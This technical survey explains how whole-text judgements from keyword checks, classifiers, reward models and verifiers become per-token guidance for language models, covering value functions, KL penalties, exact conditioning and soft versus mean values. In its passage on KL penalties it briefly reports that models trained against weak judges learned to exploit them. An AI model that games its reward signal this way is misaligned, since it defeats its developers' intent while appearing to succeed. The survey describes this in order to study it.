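# Token-level guidance for language models from judgements of whole sequences

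## Writing token by token, being judged on the whole text

Token-level guidance is a score for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that a language model might write next. These scores can reweight the model's own probabilities during writing or serve as a training signal. Often they have to come from a judge of finished texts, such as a program that looks for certain words or a network that imitates human preferences. The judge returns one verdict for the whole text, but the model chooses tokens one at a time, so the verdict must be turned into scores for individual tokens. Researchers in controlled text generation took up this problem in the late 2010s, and it has since become part of alignment, the attempt to make language models behave as people want.

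### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

A language model takes a prefix, which consists of the user's prompt, if there is one, and the tokens written so far. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The vocabulary usually has more than 20,000 tokens. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the prefix and calls the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text. It never revises tokens it has already drawn. The tokens still to come are called the continuation.

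The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

If a model gives "We" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "look" 0.2 after "We", and "forward" 0.9 after "We look", then the probability that a text opens with "We look forward" is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018.

The same arithmetic also works in reverse, splitting any distribution over finished texts into next-token probabilities, even a distribution containing only texts that a judge would accept. So the right token-level adjustments exist whenever the model can produce an acceptable text at all, but they are difficult to find.

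### Four judges and one failed sentence

A judge of finished texts is usually called a sequence-level oracle. Some oracles give a yes or no, written C, and others give a graded reward, written r.

The simplest kind of judgement is a keyword check. In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) used a program that returns 1 if a sentence contains every word on a given list and 0 otherwise. For a translation task, they instead used a style classifier, a network that labels a sentence formal or informal. Reward models are less clear-cut. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people choose the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post, then trained a network on these comparisons to give each summary a score. The released dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The first summary's score minus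 the second's is the predicted log odds that a labeller would prefer the first. The fourth kind of judgement checks answers. A mathematical verifier, for example, may compare the last line of a solution with the known result and ignore everything above it.

Some of these oracles are more reliable than others. The keyword program is exact. The formality classifier may be reacting to surface features. Meng and colleagues noticed that their system tended to remove words such as "hmm" and "gonna", which could lower the score. Reward models are trained on human judgements, and people disagree. Stiennon's labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so there was no single human verdict for the network to learn.

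A failed example shows most clearly what all four share. One of Meng and colleagues' tasks was to write a sentence with the words "look", "forward", "discuss" and "NeurIPS" (a machine-learning conference). The unguided model wrote: "Football player and forward discuss a look at the move." The oracle returns 0 because "NeurIPS" is missing, but no word in the sentence is wrong by itself. "Football" made sport the subject, and in sport a forward is a player, which leads away from conferences. The model could still have written "NeurIPS" after "a look at", but it wrote "the move" and ended the sentence. One could blame the first word for making success unlikely or the full stop for making it impossible. The oracle's 0 applies to the whole sentence, so it doesn't show which token was at fault.

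The problem is worse with the other oracles. A low reward for a summary could reflect one invented fact or a generally dull style. A wrong final answer may come from a sign dropped forty lines earlier, and sometimes two errors can cancel out and leave the final answer correct.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, called this a "granularity mismatch" and connected it with the old problem of delayed feedback in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The problem appears in REINFORCE, the field's simplest training rule, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for language models. The rule takes the reward of a sampled text, subtracts a baseline, and multiplies the result by the gradient of the text's log-probability. That log-probability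 is a sum over tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier. In the football sentence, the rule lowers the probability of "a" along with that of "Football". This error averages out over enough samples, because "a" also occurs in accepted texts, but that can take a great many samples. Researchers are still working on better ways to divide the credit among tokens, and *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (October 2026) proposes another.

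Some rules can be checked before the text is finished. A text breaks a ban on a word as soon as the word appears. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, called such rules "prefix-checkable" and noted that formality and topic are not. Even when a rule can be checked this way, a prefix that passes can still lead to a text that fails. One of their tasks was to complete a couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymes with "fear". After seven syllables, their system could have written "clear", which rhymes but comes too early. It wrote "pretty" first and then "clear", on the tenth syllable. A good score for "pretty" at that point is a prediction about the rest of the line, since "pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear".

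### Value: a forecast of later reward

In reinforcement learning, such a forecast is called a value. The value of a situation is the total reward expected from there on, given a fixed way of continuing. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies this to text by giving every token zero reward except the one that ends the text, which earns the whole reward r. The value of a prefix is then the average reward of the finished texts that the base model (the language model before any guidance) would produce from it.

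Suppose, using invented numbers for the NeurIPS task, that the base model continues the prefix "We" with "look" 20% of the time. Of the texts that begin "We look", 70% pass the keyword check, compared with 10% of the other texts that begin with "We". The value of "We" is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, and adding "look" raises it to 0.7. This increase gives information about a single token, even though the check judged only whole sentences.

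The oracle here answers yes or no, so the value of a prefix is the success probability R, the chance that the base model will continue it into a text the oracle accepts. With a graded oracle, the value is the mean score of the base model's completions. Both values depend on which model continues the text. A better model might turn "Football player and" into an acceptable text more often, so the same prefix would have a higher value under that model.

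Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows about 10⁴³ continuations of just ten tokens. In practice one either samples some continuations or trains an auxiliary model, a separate and usually smaller network, to predict the value from the prefix.

### Why distance from the base model has a price

Always taking the token that gives the prefix the highest value could produce text that satisfies the oracle but is ungrammatical or meaningless. For example, "look forward discuss NeurIPS" passes the keyword check perfectly but is not a sentence. Grammar and sense come from the base model, and maximizing the value will not preserve them if the oracle tests for neither.

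*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a model that maximises only expected reward puts all its probability on the single best text, or on the few that tie for best. It therefore stops producing varied text, even if the reward captures human preferences without error.

Alignment methods therefore penalize distance from the base model, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of a new distribution q from the base model p is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over texts y drawn from q, where q(y)/p(y) is how many times more likely the text is under q than under p. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the base model is evenly split between two next words and the new model favours one of them 90 to 10, the divergence for that choice is 0.37 nats. It rises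 to 0.69 if the new model always picks the same word. Divergences add up along a text, so a hundred tokens at an average of 0.05 nats each come to 5 nats. Swapping q and p generally gives a different number, and methods differ in the order they use.

The common objective is the expected reward minus η times this divergence, where η sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be meaningful.

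The evidence for the second reason is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared scores from the reward model used in training with scores from a "gold" model that stood in for the true preference. At a given KL distance, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and every model trained against a weak judge still learned to exploit it.

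How far a model moves from its base model matters, however that distance is controlled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller, so past a certain distance, moving further gains nothing without more comparisons. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its earlier skills a fine-tuned model forgets, whatever the training method. Use of the KL penalty still varies. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that recent training for reasoning often reduces or drops the penalty to encourage exploration, while *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as still widely used to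 preserve what a model already knows.

### Best-of-K: using the oracle without any guidance

Best-of-K avoids the token problem by drawing K complete texts from the base model, scoring each with the oracle, and keeping the best. It needs no training beyond any used to produce the oracle. It also stays close to the base model, with a KL divergence of at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.64 nats for K = 4 and 2.93 for K = 50. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats, because models further from the base showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward. The bound reaches 10 nats only when K is about 60,000.

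Best-of-K needs many drafts when successes are rare. If the base model succeeds one time in ten, 16 drafts have an 81% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, that chance is under 2%, and raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 drafts. Tasks with rare successes are easy to find. On Yang and Klein's couplets, which had to satisfy metre, rhyme and sentence ending together, the unguided GPT-2 model had a success rate of zero over 154 opening lines. Best-of-K also finishes every draft, even those that went wrong at the second word, and the user sees nothing until all K are complete.

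### From attribute classifiers to value functions

Guided decoding grew out of attempts to avoid both this waste and the expense of retraining. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) kept GPT-2's weights fixed and used a word list or a small classifier to adjust its activations before each token. This took 3 to 10 gradient steps per token and made generation about fifty times slower. *GeDi*, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), instead used a smaller language model to score all candidate tokens at once, which was over 30 times faster than PPLM. FUDGE (2021) trained its classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would meet the requirement. Meng and colleagues (2022), who introduced NADO, stated the general task as decomposing a sequence-level oracle into token-level guidance. Mudgal and colleagues then identified the prefix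 score with the value function of reinforcement learning, which connected guided decoding to the KL-penalised objective that alignment researchers were already using. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) has since applied a token-level reward model to systems that take images as well as text.

### Steering a fixed model, or training it

All of these methods steer the model during decoding and leave its weights fixed. Whoever runs the system can change the strength of the guidance, combine it with other guidance or switch it off. Yang and colleagues instead use token scores to train the language model itself. Korbak and colleagues argued that decoding-time methods and KL-penalised fine-tuning are two ways of approximating the same target distribution, the base model updated to take account of the reward. However, steering requires a score for every plausible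 next token at every step, while a user waits, and a bad score immediately harms the text. Training needs scores only for the tokens in its samples, and the trained model writes without them, but a new reward requires retraining.

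## The exact guidance implied by a yes-or-no oracle

The success probability R of a prefix is the combined probability of all the acceptable ways in which the base model could continue it:

R(prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix) · C(prefix + continuation)

The sum runs over every possible continuation, and C is 1 if the oracle accepts the finished text and 0 if it doesn't. Before the model has written anything, R(prompt) is the base model's overall acceptance rate. Once the text is finished, there is nothing left to sum over, so R equals C.

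Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The oracle accepts 10% of the texts the model writes after A and 60% of those it writes after B. So R(A) = 0.1, R(B) = 0.6, and R(prompt) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3.

### The target distribution

Suppose someone draws many texts from the base model and throws away every one the oracle rejects. The texts that remain follow the distribution

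q*(y) = p(y) · C(y) / R(prompt)

q* is the base model conditioned on success. It gives rejected texts probability zero and scales up the base probabilities of accepted texts so that they add to one. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that q* exists only if R(prompt) is above zero. Otherwise, the base model gives every acceptable text probability zero, and reweighting can't change that.

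Of every 100 texts in the example, 60 begin with A and 40 with B. The oracle accepts 6 of the first group and 24 of the second, so a fifth of the accepted texts begin with A. That gives q*(A) = 0.2 and q*(B) = 0.8.

Scaling doesn't change the odds between any two accepted texts. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* with a model that is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If both sentences satisfy the constraint, the ratio under q* is still 100 to 1. They call this a clear advantage of q* as a target, since it doesn't distort the model's knowledge. However, q* also preserves any mistakes the oracle doesn't test for.

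### From whole texts to single tokens

The same counting works at any prefix. Under the base model, the accepted texts that begin with a given prefix have a total probability of p(prefix) · R(prefix). Dividing by R(prompt) gives the probability of that prefix under q*. To get the probability of the next token t, divide the result for the longer prefix by the result for the shorter one. R(prompt) cancels:

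q*(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) · R(prefix + t) / R(prefix)

So the exact guidance multiplies each token's base probability by the success probability after the token divided by the success probability before it. In the example, this factor is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for A and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for B. A token that leaves the chance of success unchanged keeps its base probability.

Multiplying these factors along a whole text confirms the result, because each R in a numerator cancels with the same R in the next denominator. This leaves C(y)/R(prompt), the factor in the definition of q*. At each step the new probabilities add to one without rescaling, because the R of a prefix is the average of R one token later under the base model (the consistency condition).

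Yang and Klein derived the rule from Bayes' theorem. Given that the finished text will have some attribute, the probability of a token is proportional to its base probability times the probability of the attribute once the token is added. Researchers working on formal grammars have since derived the rule again. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as a Doob transform, a standard construction in probability theory for conditioning a random process on a later event.

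*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the computation exact guidance saves over discarding failed drafts can grow exponentially with length. If a base model writes 30 fair coin flips and the oracle accepts only 30 heads, discarding failures takes about a billion drafts on average. Exact guidance succeeds on the first draft, because R doubles with every head and drops to zero with the first tail, so the guidance multiplies the probability of heads by 2 and that of tails by 0.

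### Why no other decomposition exists

Only one set of next-token probabilities produces q*. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of the texts that begin with it, so two models that agree on every finished text also agree on every prefix. Next-token probabilities are ratios of prefix probabilities, so the models must agree on them too. Meng and colleagues give a longer proof that works backwards from the last token over a finite set of texts. The direct argument given here requires only that the model always stops eventually.

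If R is zero at some prefix, the formula gives 0/0. The guided model never generates such a prefix, so its next-token probabilities there can be anything. The argument also determines only the guided model's probabilities, not the scores behind them, because multiplying every candidate's R by the same constant changes nothing once the program rescales the results to add to one.

The formula also shows which tokens were to blame for the failed NeurIPS sentence. "Football" gets a factor below 1 if it made the missing word less likely to appear. The full stop gets a factor of zero because it ended the sentence without that word.

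### Which way round the divergence goes

q* is the base model conditioned on success. It is also the distribution closest to the base model among those that never produce a rejected text, though this depends on the measure of closeness. Meng and colleagues write their objective as minimising KL(p||q), which taken literally has no solution. KL(p||q) averages ln(p(y)/q(y)) over texts drawn from the base model p, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to any text that p can produce. The constraint requires q to give zero probability to every rejected text, so if the base model ever fails, every permitted q has an infinite divergence, including q*. In the example, q would have to exclude 70% of what the base model writes.

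The solution they state is nevertheless correct for the opposite order, KL(q||p). Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already set up the problem that way, and Kim and colleagues give a short proof. Let q be any distribution that produces only accepted texts. On those texts p(y) = R(prompt) · q*(y), so

ln(q(y)/p(y)) = ln(q(y)/q*(y)) − ln R(prompt)

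Averaging both sides over texts drawn from q gives

KL(q||p) = KL(q||q*) − ln R(prompt)

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. So q* is the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −ln R(prompt).

Any method that guarantees acceptance, whether by decoding or by training, must have a KL divergence from the base model of at least −ln R(prompt). This minimum is 1.204 nats when R(prompt) = 0.3 and 6.9 nats when the acceptance rate is one in a thousand.

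In the example, the choice of first token accounts for only 0.335 of the 1.204 nats. The other 0.869 come from guiding the rest of the text. If the guidance stops after the first token and the base model finishes alone, the acceptance rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. That is better than 0.30 but well below 1, because the base model still fails 40% of the time after B. Always choosing B would raise the rate to 0.60, but it would diverge from the base model by 0.916 nats and remove every text that begins with A, including the ones the oracle accepts.

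### What R is mistaken for

The exact guidance differs from the oracle's score of the unfinished text, though the two are often confused. The keyword check returns 0 on both "We look forward" and "Football player and", although the first is much closer to success. Yang and Klein report that their system, when asked to write about space, produced the phrase "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, so a score of the text so far would not have rewarded it. It was still a good choice because it led easily to "Earth", which was on the list.

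R also differs from the best outcome still reachable. Programs that force a model to write valid code or JSON (a common data format) usually use masking, which blocks any token that would make a valid text impossible and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. As *GrammarRL* (2026) observes, a permitted token is one from which the text can still be completed, however unlikely that is.

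*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with a toy grammar. The grammar accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string that begins with 1, 17 strings in all. The base model picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so q* gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so each keeps its probability of one half. After a 0, masking forces four more zeros, so the model generates 00000 half the time. Weighting each digit by R would prevent this, since R is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1.

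Nie and colleagues prove that masking gives the right distribution only if R is the same for every permitted token. They measured the error when Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, wrote strings of balanced brackets up to 16 symbols long. The total variation distance between the masked distribution and q* was 0.996, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. This case is extreme because without masking the model produced a valid string about once in ten million attempts. On small sets of valid JSON strings, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

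The same thing happens in ordinary prose. If the oracle bans the word "malaria", masking acts only when the model is about to write it, and then forces some other word. Kim and colleagues point out that q* would act earlier, making openings about mosquitoes and the risk they bring less likely, because those openings tend to lead to the banned word.

Training labels in work on mathematical reasoning have the same ambiguity. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to score a partial solution from sampled continuations. The soft estimate is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Only the soft estimate approximates R. With eight continuations each, a prefix with R = 0.1 would get a hard estimate of 1 in 57% of cases and a prefix with R = 0.6 almost always would,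 so the two often get the same hard estimate.

R is easily mistaken for a label of whether a token is good. An R of 0.6 after a token is an improvement if R was 0.3 before it and a setback if R was 0.9. Even the change in R measures only how the token affects this base model's chances. A correct step in a proof can have a low R because the model usually makes mistakes in what follows, and a wrong step can have a high R if the model tends to correct it later.

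Research on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, has often conflated judging whether a step is correct with predicting eventual success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the name covers both kinds of model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that training on the outcomes of sampled continuations in effect produces the predictive kind, and *SCAN* (2025) attributes the resulting errors mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. Reflecting those limits is a defect when checking a proof but is desirable when guiding the base model, since the formula for q* uses the base model's own chance of success, including the effect of its mistakes.

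### Settling for less than full acceptance

Sometimes a fixed share of acceptable texts is enough. Meng and colleagues give the example of a model that should write about sport 80% of the time. Call the required rate r. The closest distribution to the base model then multiplies the probability of every accepted text by α = r/R(prompt) and that of every rejected text by β = (1 − r)/(1 − R(prompt)). The token-level rule keeps its shape, with

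αR + β(1 − R)

in place of R, both after the token and before it. Setting r = 1 makes β zero and brings back the earlier rule. Setting r to the base model's own acceptance rate makes α and β both 1, and the guidance disappears.

With r = 0.8, the A/B model should begin with A 31% of the time and with B 69%. Its KL divergence from the base model is then 0.534 nats, less than half the divergence at full acceptance. Raising acceptance from 80% to 100% therefore adds more divergence than raising it from 30% to 80%.

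For any r strictly between 0 and 1, both orders of the KL divergence give the same best q, which keeps the base model's proportions within the accepted texts and within the rejected ones. As r approaches 1, this q approaches the q* of the strict constraint, while KL(p||q) grows without limit. This may be why the wrong order in the NADO paper did not introduce errors into its formulas.

Khalifa and colleagues treat such requirements more generally. They might require every text to be about sport and half of the texts to mention a female character. They weight each text by exp(λ) if it has the feature and by 1 if it lacks it, and adjust λ until the feature appears at the required rate. For a single yes-or-no feature, this gives the same solution, with exp(λ) equal to α/β. In the example, λ is 2.23. Graded rewards also lead to exponential weights.

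A required rate of 80% applies to the model's output as a whole. It doesn't guarantee that any particular text will pass, and one in five will still fail.

### Why enumeration cannot deliver R

R is a sum over too many continuations to list, and Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that a general shortcut for computing it is unlikely to exist. They describe a model that writes a random string of m zeros and ones, each standing for a true-or-false choice. The model stops there if the choices satisfy a given logical formula, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. The oracle only checks whether the text has the shorter length. R(prompt) is then the number of satisfying strings divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it exactly would give the number of solutions to any such formula. Counting solutions is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard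 as deciding whether one exists, and nobody knows an efficient method for either problem.

In that construction the oracle is trivial and the difficulty comes from the model, but it can also come from the oracle. Nie and colleagues prove that computing R is #P-hard for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as program code, even when the base model ignores the prefix and draws every token from the same fixed distribution. Building q* into a new model does not always avoid the difficulty. Kim and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, there are base models and oracles, both fast to run, for which no fast token-by-token model reproduces q* exactly.

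These worst-case results rest on contrived examples, so they don't establish how hard R is to compute for a keyword check on a particular model. Some cases are easy. A required opening needs no guidance, since generation can start from it. If the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the last few tokens and the rule can be checked with limited memory, dynamic programming gives R exactly. This doesn't work in general for modern language models, because their next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix. R can also be computed when the list of valid texts is short. Nie and colleagues did this for sets of up to 2,000 JSON strings, and the gap to q* vanished to within numerical precision.

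Sampling a hundred continuations estimates an R of 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.05. But scoring every token in a vocabulary of 20,000 this way would take two million continuations for each token chosen, and where R is one in a thousand, a hundred continuations would usually include no successes. Practical systems therefore use auxiliary models.

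## Graded rewards and two different values of a prefix

A reward model might score one summary 3.1 and another 4.7. These scores do not divide texts into accepted and rejected, so there is no success to condition on. The usual target is instead the distribution q that maximises expected reward minus η · KL(q||p). The resulting token rule has the same form as before, with an average of exp(r/η) in place of R.

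### From the objective to the next token

Let W(prefix) be the base model's average of exp(r/η) over all continuations of a prefix:

W(prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix) · exp(r(prefix + continuation)/η)

The best q multiplies the base probability of each text by exp(r/η) and rescales the results to add to one:

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/η) / W(prompt)

To see why this is best, solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = η ln(q*(y)/p(y)) + η ln W(prompt). Averaging over texts drawn from any q and subtracting the penalty then gives

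expected reward − η · KL(q||p) = η ln W(prompt) − η · KL(q||q*)

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals q*. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). One extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by 2.7 when η = 1 and by about 22,000 when η = 0.1.

The step from texts to tokens is the same as for a yes-or-no oracle, and gives

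q*(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) · W(prefix + t) / W(prefix)

The soft value of a prefix is η ln W(prefix). Applying the identity above from that prefix onwards shows that the soft value equals the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty for the remaining tokens, that any guided model could get.

In most reinforcement learning problems, soft values must be computed backwards from the end, because each depends on the values one step later. In text generation, however, adding a token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, and Zhou and colleagues show that the backward calculation therefore reduces to a single average over the base model's completions. This means that samples from the base model are enough to estimate how well the best guided model would do before anyone builds it. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula to build guidance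 from pairwise preferences.

### The yes-or-no oracle as a special case

Setting r = ln C and η = 1 gives the earlier rule, because exp(ln C) = C and W becomes R. A rejected text has a reward of ln 0, or minus infinity, so the objective excludes any q that could produce one. The maximum of the objective is ln R(prompt), the negative of the smallest KL divergence possible when q produces only accepted texts. Any other η gives the same q*, because r is always zero or minus infinity, and dividing either by η leaves it unchanged.

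A mathematical verifier usually pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Failure then has only a finite cost, and the weight becomes

W = R · exp(1/η) + (1 − R)

This is the rule for allowing less than full acceptance, with α/β = exp(1/η). In the previous section's A/B example, the oracle accepts 30% of the model's outputs. Setting η = 1 raises acceptance to 54%, η = 0.45 to about 80%, and η = 0.1 to 99.99%.

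### Averaging before or after the exponential

Mudgal and colleagues use a different weight. They multiply each token's base probability by exp(mean value/η), where the mean value is the average reward of the base model's completions after that token is added. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same rule independently in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. Both methods average the rewards and then take the exponential, while the exact rule averages the exponentials of the rewards.

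The order matters because the exponential function curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(r/η) is at least the exponential of the average, so the soft value is never below the mean value. They are equal only if every possible continuation earns the same reward. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the exact gap:

soft value = mean value + η · KL(p||q*)

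The divergence here is between the base model's continuations and the ideally guided ones. If the rewards vary little compared with η, the gap between the two values is close to the variance of the rewards divided by 2η. The soft value therefore includes a bonus for prefixes whose rewards vary more. This bonus vanishes as η grows. As η approaches zero, the soft value approaches the best reward still reachable from the prefix.

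Rescaling the probabilities cancels any bonus that is the same for every candidate token, so the two rules differ only when the reward varies more after some tokens than after others.

### A rare reward on the right

Zhou and colleagues give a small tree in which this happens. The model first goes left or right. Every ending on the left has a reward of 0.1. On the right, the model makes a second choice, where the base model has a 0.05 probability of picking an ending with a reward of 1 and otherwise picks one with a reward of 0. The mean values are 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right.

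Suppose the base model is equally likely to go either way, and η = 0.1. Mean-value guidance weights left by exp(1) = 2.72 and right by exp(0.5) = 1.65, so it goes left 62% of the time. Soft-value guidance gives left the same 2.72 but gives right 0.05 · exp(10) + 0.95, which is about 1,102, so it goes right 99.8% of the time. Each rule then guides the second choice too, with these results:

| | Goes left | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
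|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Mean-value guidance | 62% | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.32 |
| Soft-value guidance | 0.2% | 0.997 | 3.65 | 0.63 |

The soft value of going right is 0.70, which is the expected reward of 0.999 minus a penalty of 0.299 for nearly always choosing an ending that the base model chooses 5% of the time.

Soft-value guidance also moves much further from the base model here than the mean-value rule does, so comparing them both at η = 0.1 is not quite fair. Raising η to about 0.26 for soft-value guidance lowers its KL divergence to 1.16 nats, the same as the mean-value rule's at η = 0.1. Its average reward is then 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the mean-value rule. The mean-value rule's average reward in this tree never exceeds 0.47, and it falls towards 0.1 as η approaches zero, because the rule ends up always going left.

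The two rules almost agree when the penalty is strong. At η = 1, both make left slightly more likely than right, with probabilities of 51.2% for the mean value and 50.4% for the soft value. Reaching the ending with reward 1 would then add more KL penalty than reward. The soft-value rule makes right more likely once η falls below about 0.73.

Zhou and colleagues also use the tree to argue that mean-value guidance can move further from the base model than soft-value guidance. They say that as η approaches zero, the KL divergence from the base model approaches ln(1/p_L) for mean-value guidance and ln(1/p_R) for soft-value guidance, where p_L and p_R are the base probabilities of left and right. But these formulas include only the divergence from the first choice, between left and right. Soft-value guidance must also pick the 5% ending, which adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats. So their conclusion holds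 only if the base model is more than twenty times as likely to go right as left. If the two branches are equally likely, the divergence is 3.69 nats for soft-value guidance and 0.69 nats for mean-value guidance.

The two values also assign different credit to the first token of a successful text. When a text goes right and then earns 1, the mean value goes from 0.075 to 0.05 to 1, so the first step looks like a mistake. The soft value, at η = 0.1, goes from 0.63 to 0.70 to 1, so the same step earns credit. In both cases the changes add up to the final reward minus the starting value. As *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out, a judgement of the finished text doesn't uniquely determine how to divide the reward among its tokens.

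### Who writes the rest of the text?

Mudgal and colleagues can reasonably reply that their rule is exactly optimal for the objective they chose. For each prefix, that objective is the gain in mean value from the next token minus η times the KL divergence of that token's distribution. They prove that the mean-value rule is its unique maximiser, and they say that the formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind most fine-tuning on human preferences. They also acknowledge that their experiments measure KL over whole texts, which favours methods that directly optimise the trade-off between reward and whole-text KL.

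The two objectives have the same penalty, since token divergences add up along a text when averaged over prefixes written by the guided model, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out. The objectives differ in which model is assumed to write the text after the next token. The mean value is calculated as if the base model wrote all of it, which would be right if the guidance were about to stop. In the tree, the mean value of the right branch therefore depends on a second choice that the base model usually gets wrong, although the guided model would almost always get it right.

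Zhang equates the mean-value rule with one step of policy mirror descent, a training method that improves a model gradually. In training, the next step can start from the improved model, using new estimates of that model's values. Guided decoding with a fixed mean value takes only the first step.

With exact values, that one step still guarantees an average reward at least as high as the base model's, because the rule shifts probability towards tokens with higher mean values at every prefix. However, it doesn't guarantee the best trade-off between reward and KL.

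Han and colleagues also claim that the mean-value rule solves the problem for whole texts, which is to maximise expected reward while keeping KL divergence below a limit. The tree is a counterexample. Their proof imposes the limit separately at every prefix, which is stricter. It also assumes that the choice of a token affects only that token's term in the objective, but the choice also determines which prefixes come later.

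According to Zhang, the per-token rule reproduces q* only if the rescaling factors it applies along a text multiply to the same number for every text. These factors are larger where the next choice matters more, so texts that pass through a decisive choice lose probability relative to q*. In the tree at η = 0.1, the factor at the second choice on the right is 669 and the left branch has no second choice, so the odds the two rules give differ by a factor of 669.

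The soft value's advantage depends on the model making the later choice. Suppose the right branch instead called an outside tool that returned a good result 5% of the time, whatever the model wrote. Averaging exp(r/η) over completions would still give that branch a value of 0.70, even though guidance could not make the tool succeed more often. Zhang warns of this problem for systems with random tool outputs. The correct value is the ordinary average reward over the tool's possible outputs, which is 0.05, so left is the better choice.

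### Results on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The base models were the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, open-weight models released in 2024. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their own method, Q♯, used an auxiliary model with 1 billion parameters and η = 0.1.

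| Base model and test | Unguided accuracy | Mean-value accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | Mean-value KL | Q♯ KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The differences in accuracy are small. The MATH test had 500 problems, so the 1.4-point lead with Llama 3.1 is about seven problems, and the published figures have no error bars. The difference in KL is more convincing, because the mean-value baseline moved two to three times as far from the base model in all four comparisons.

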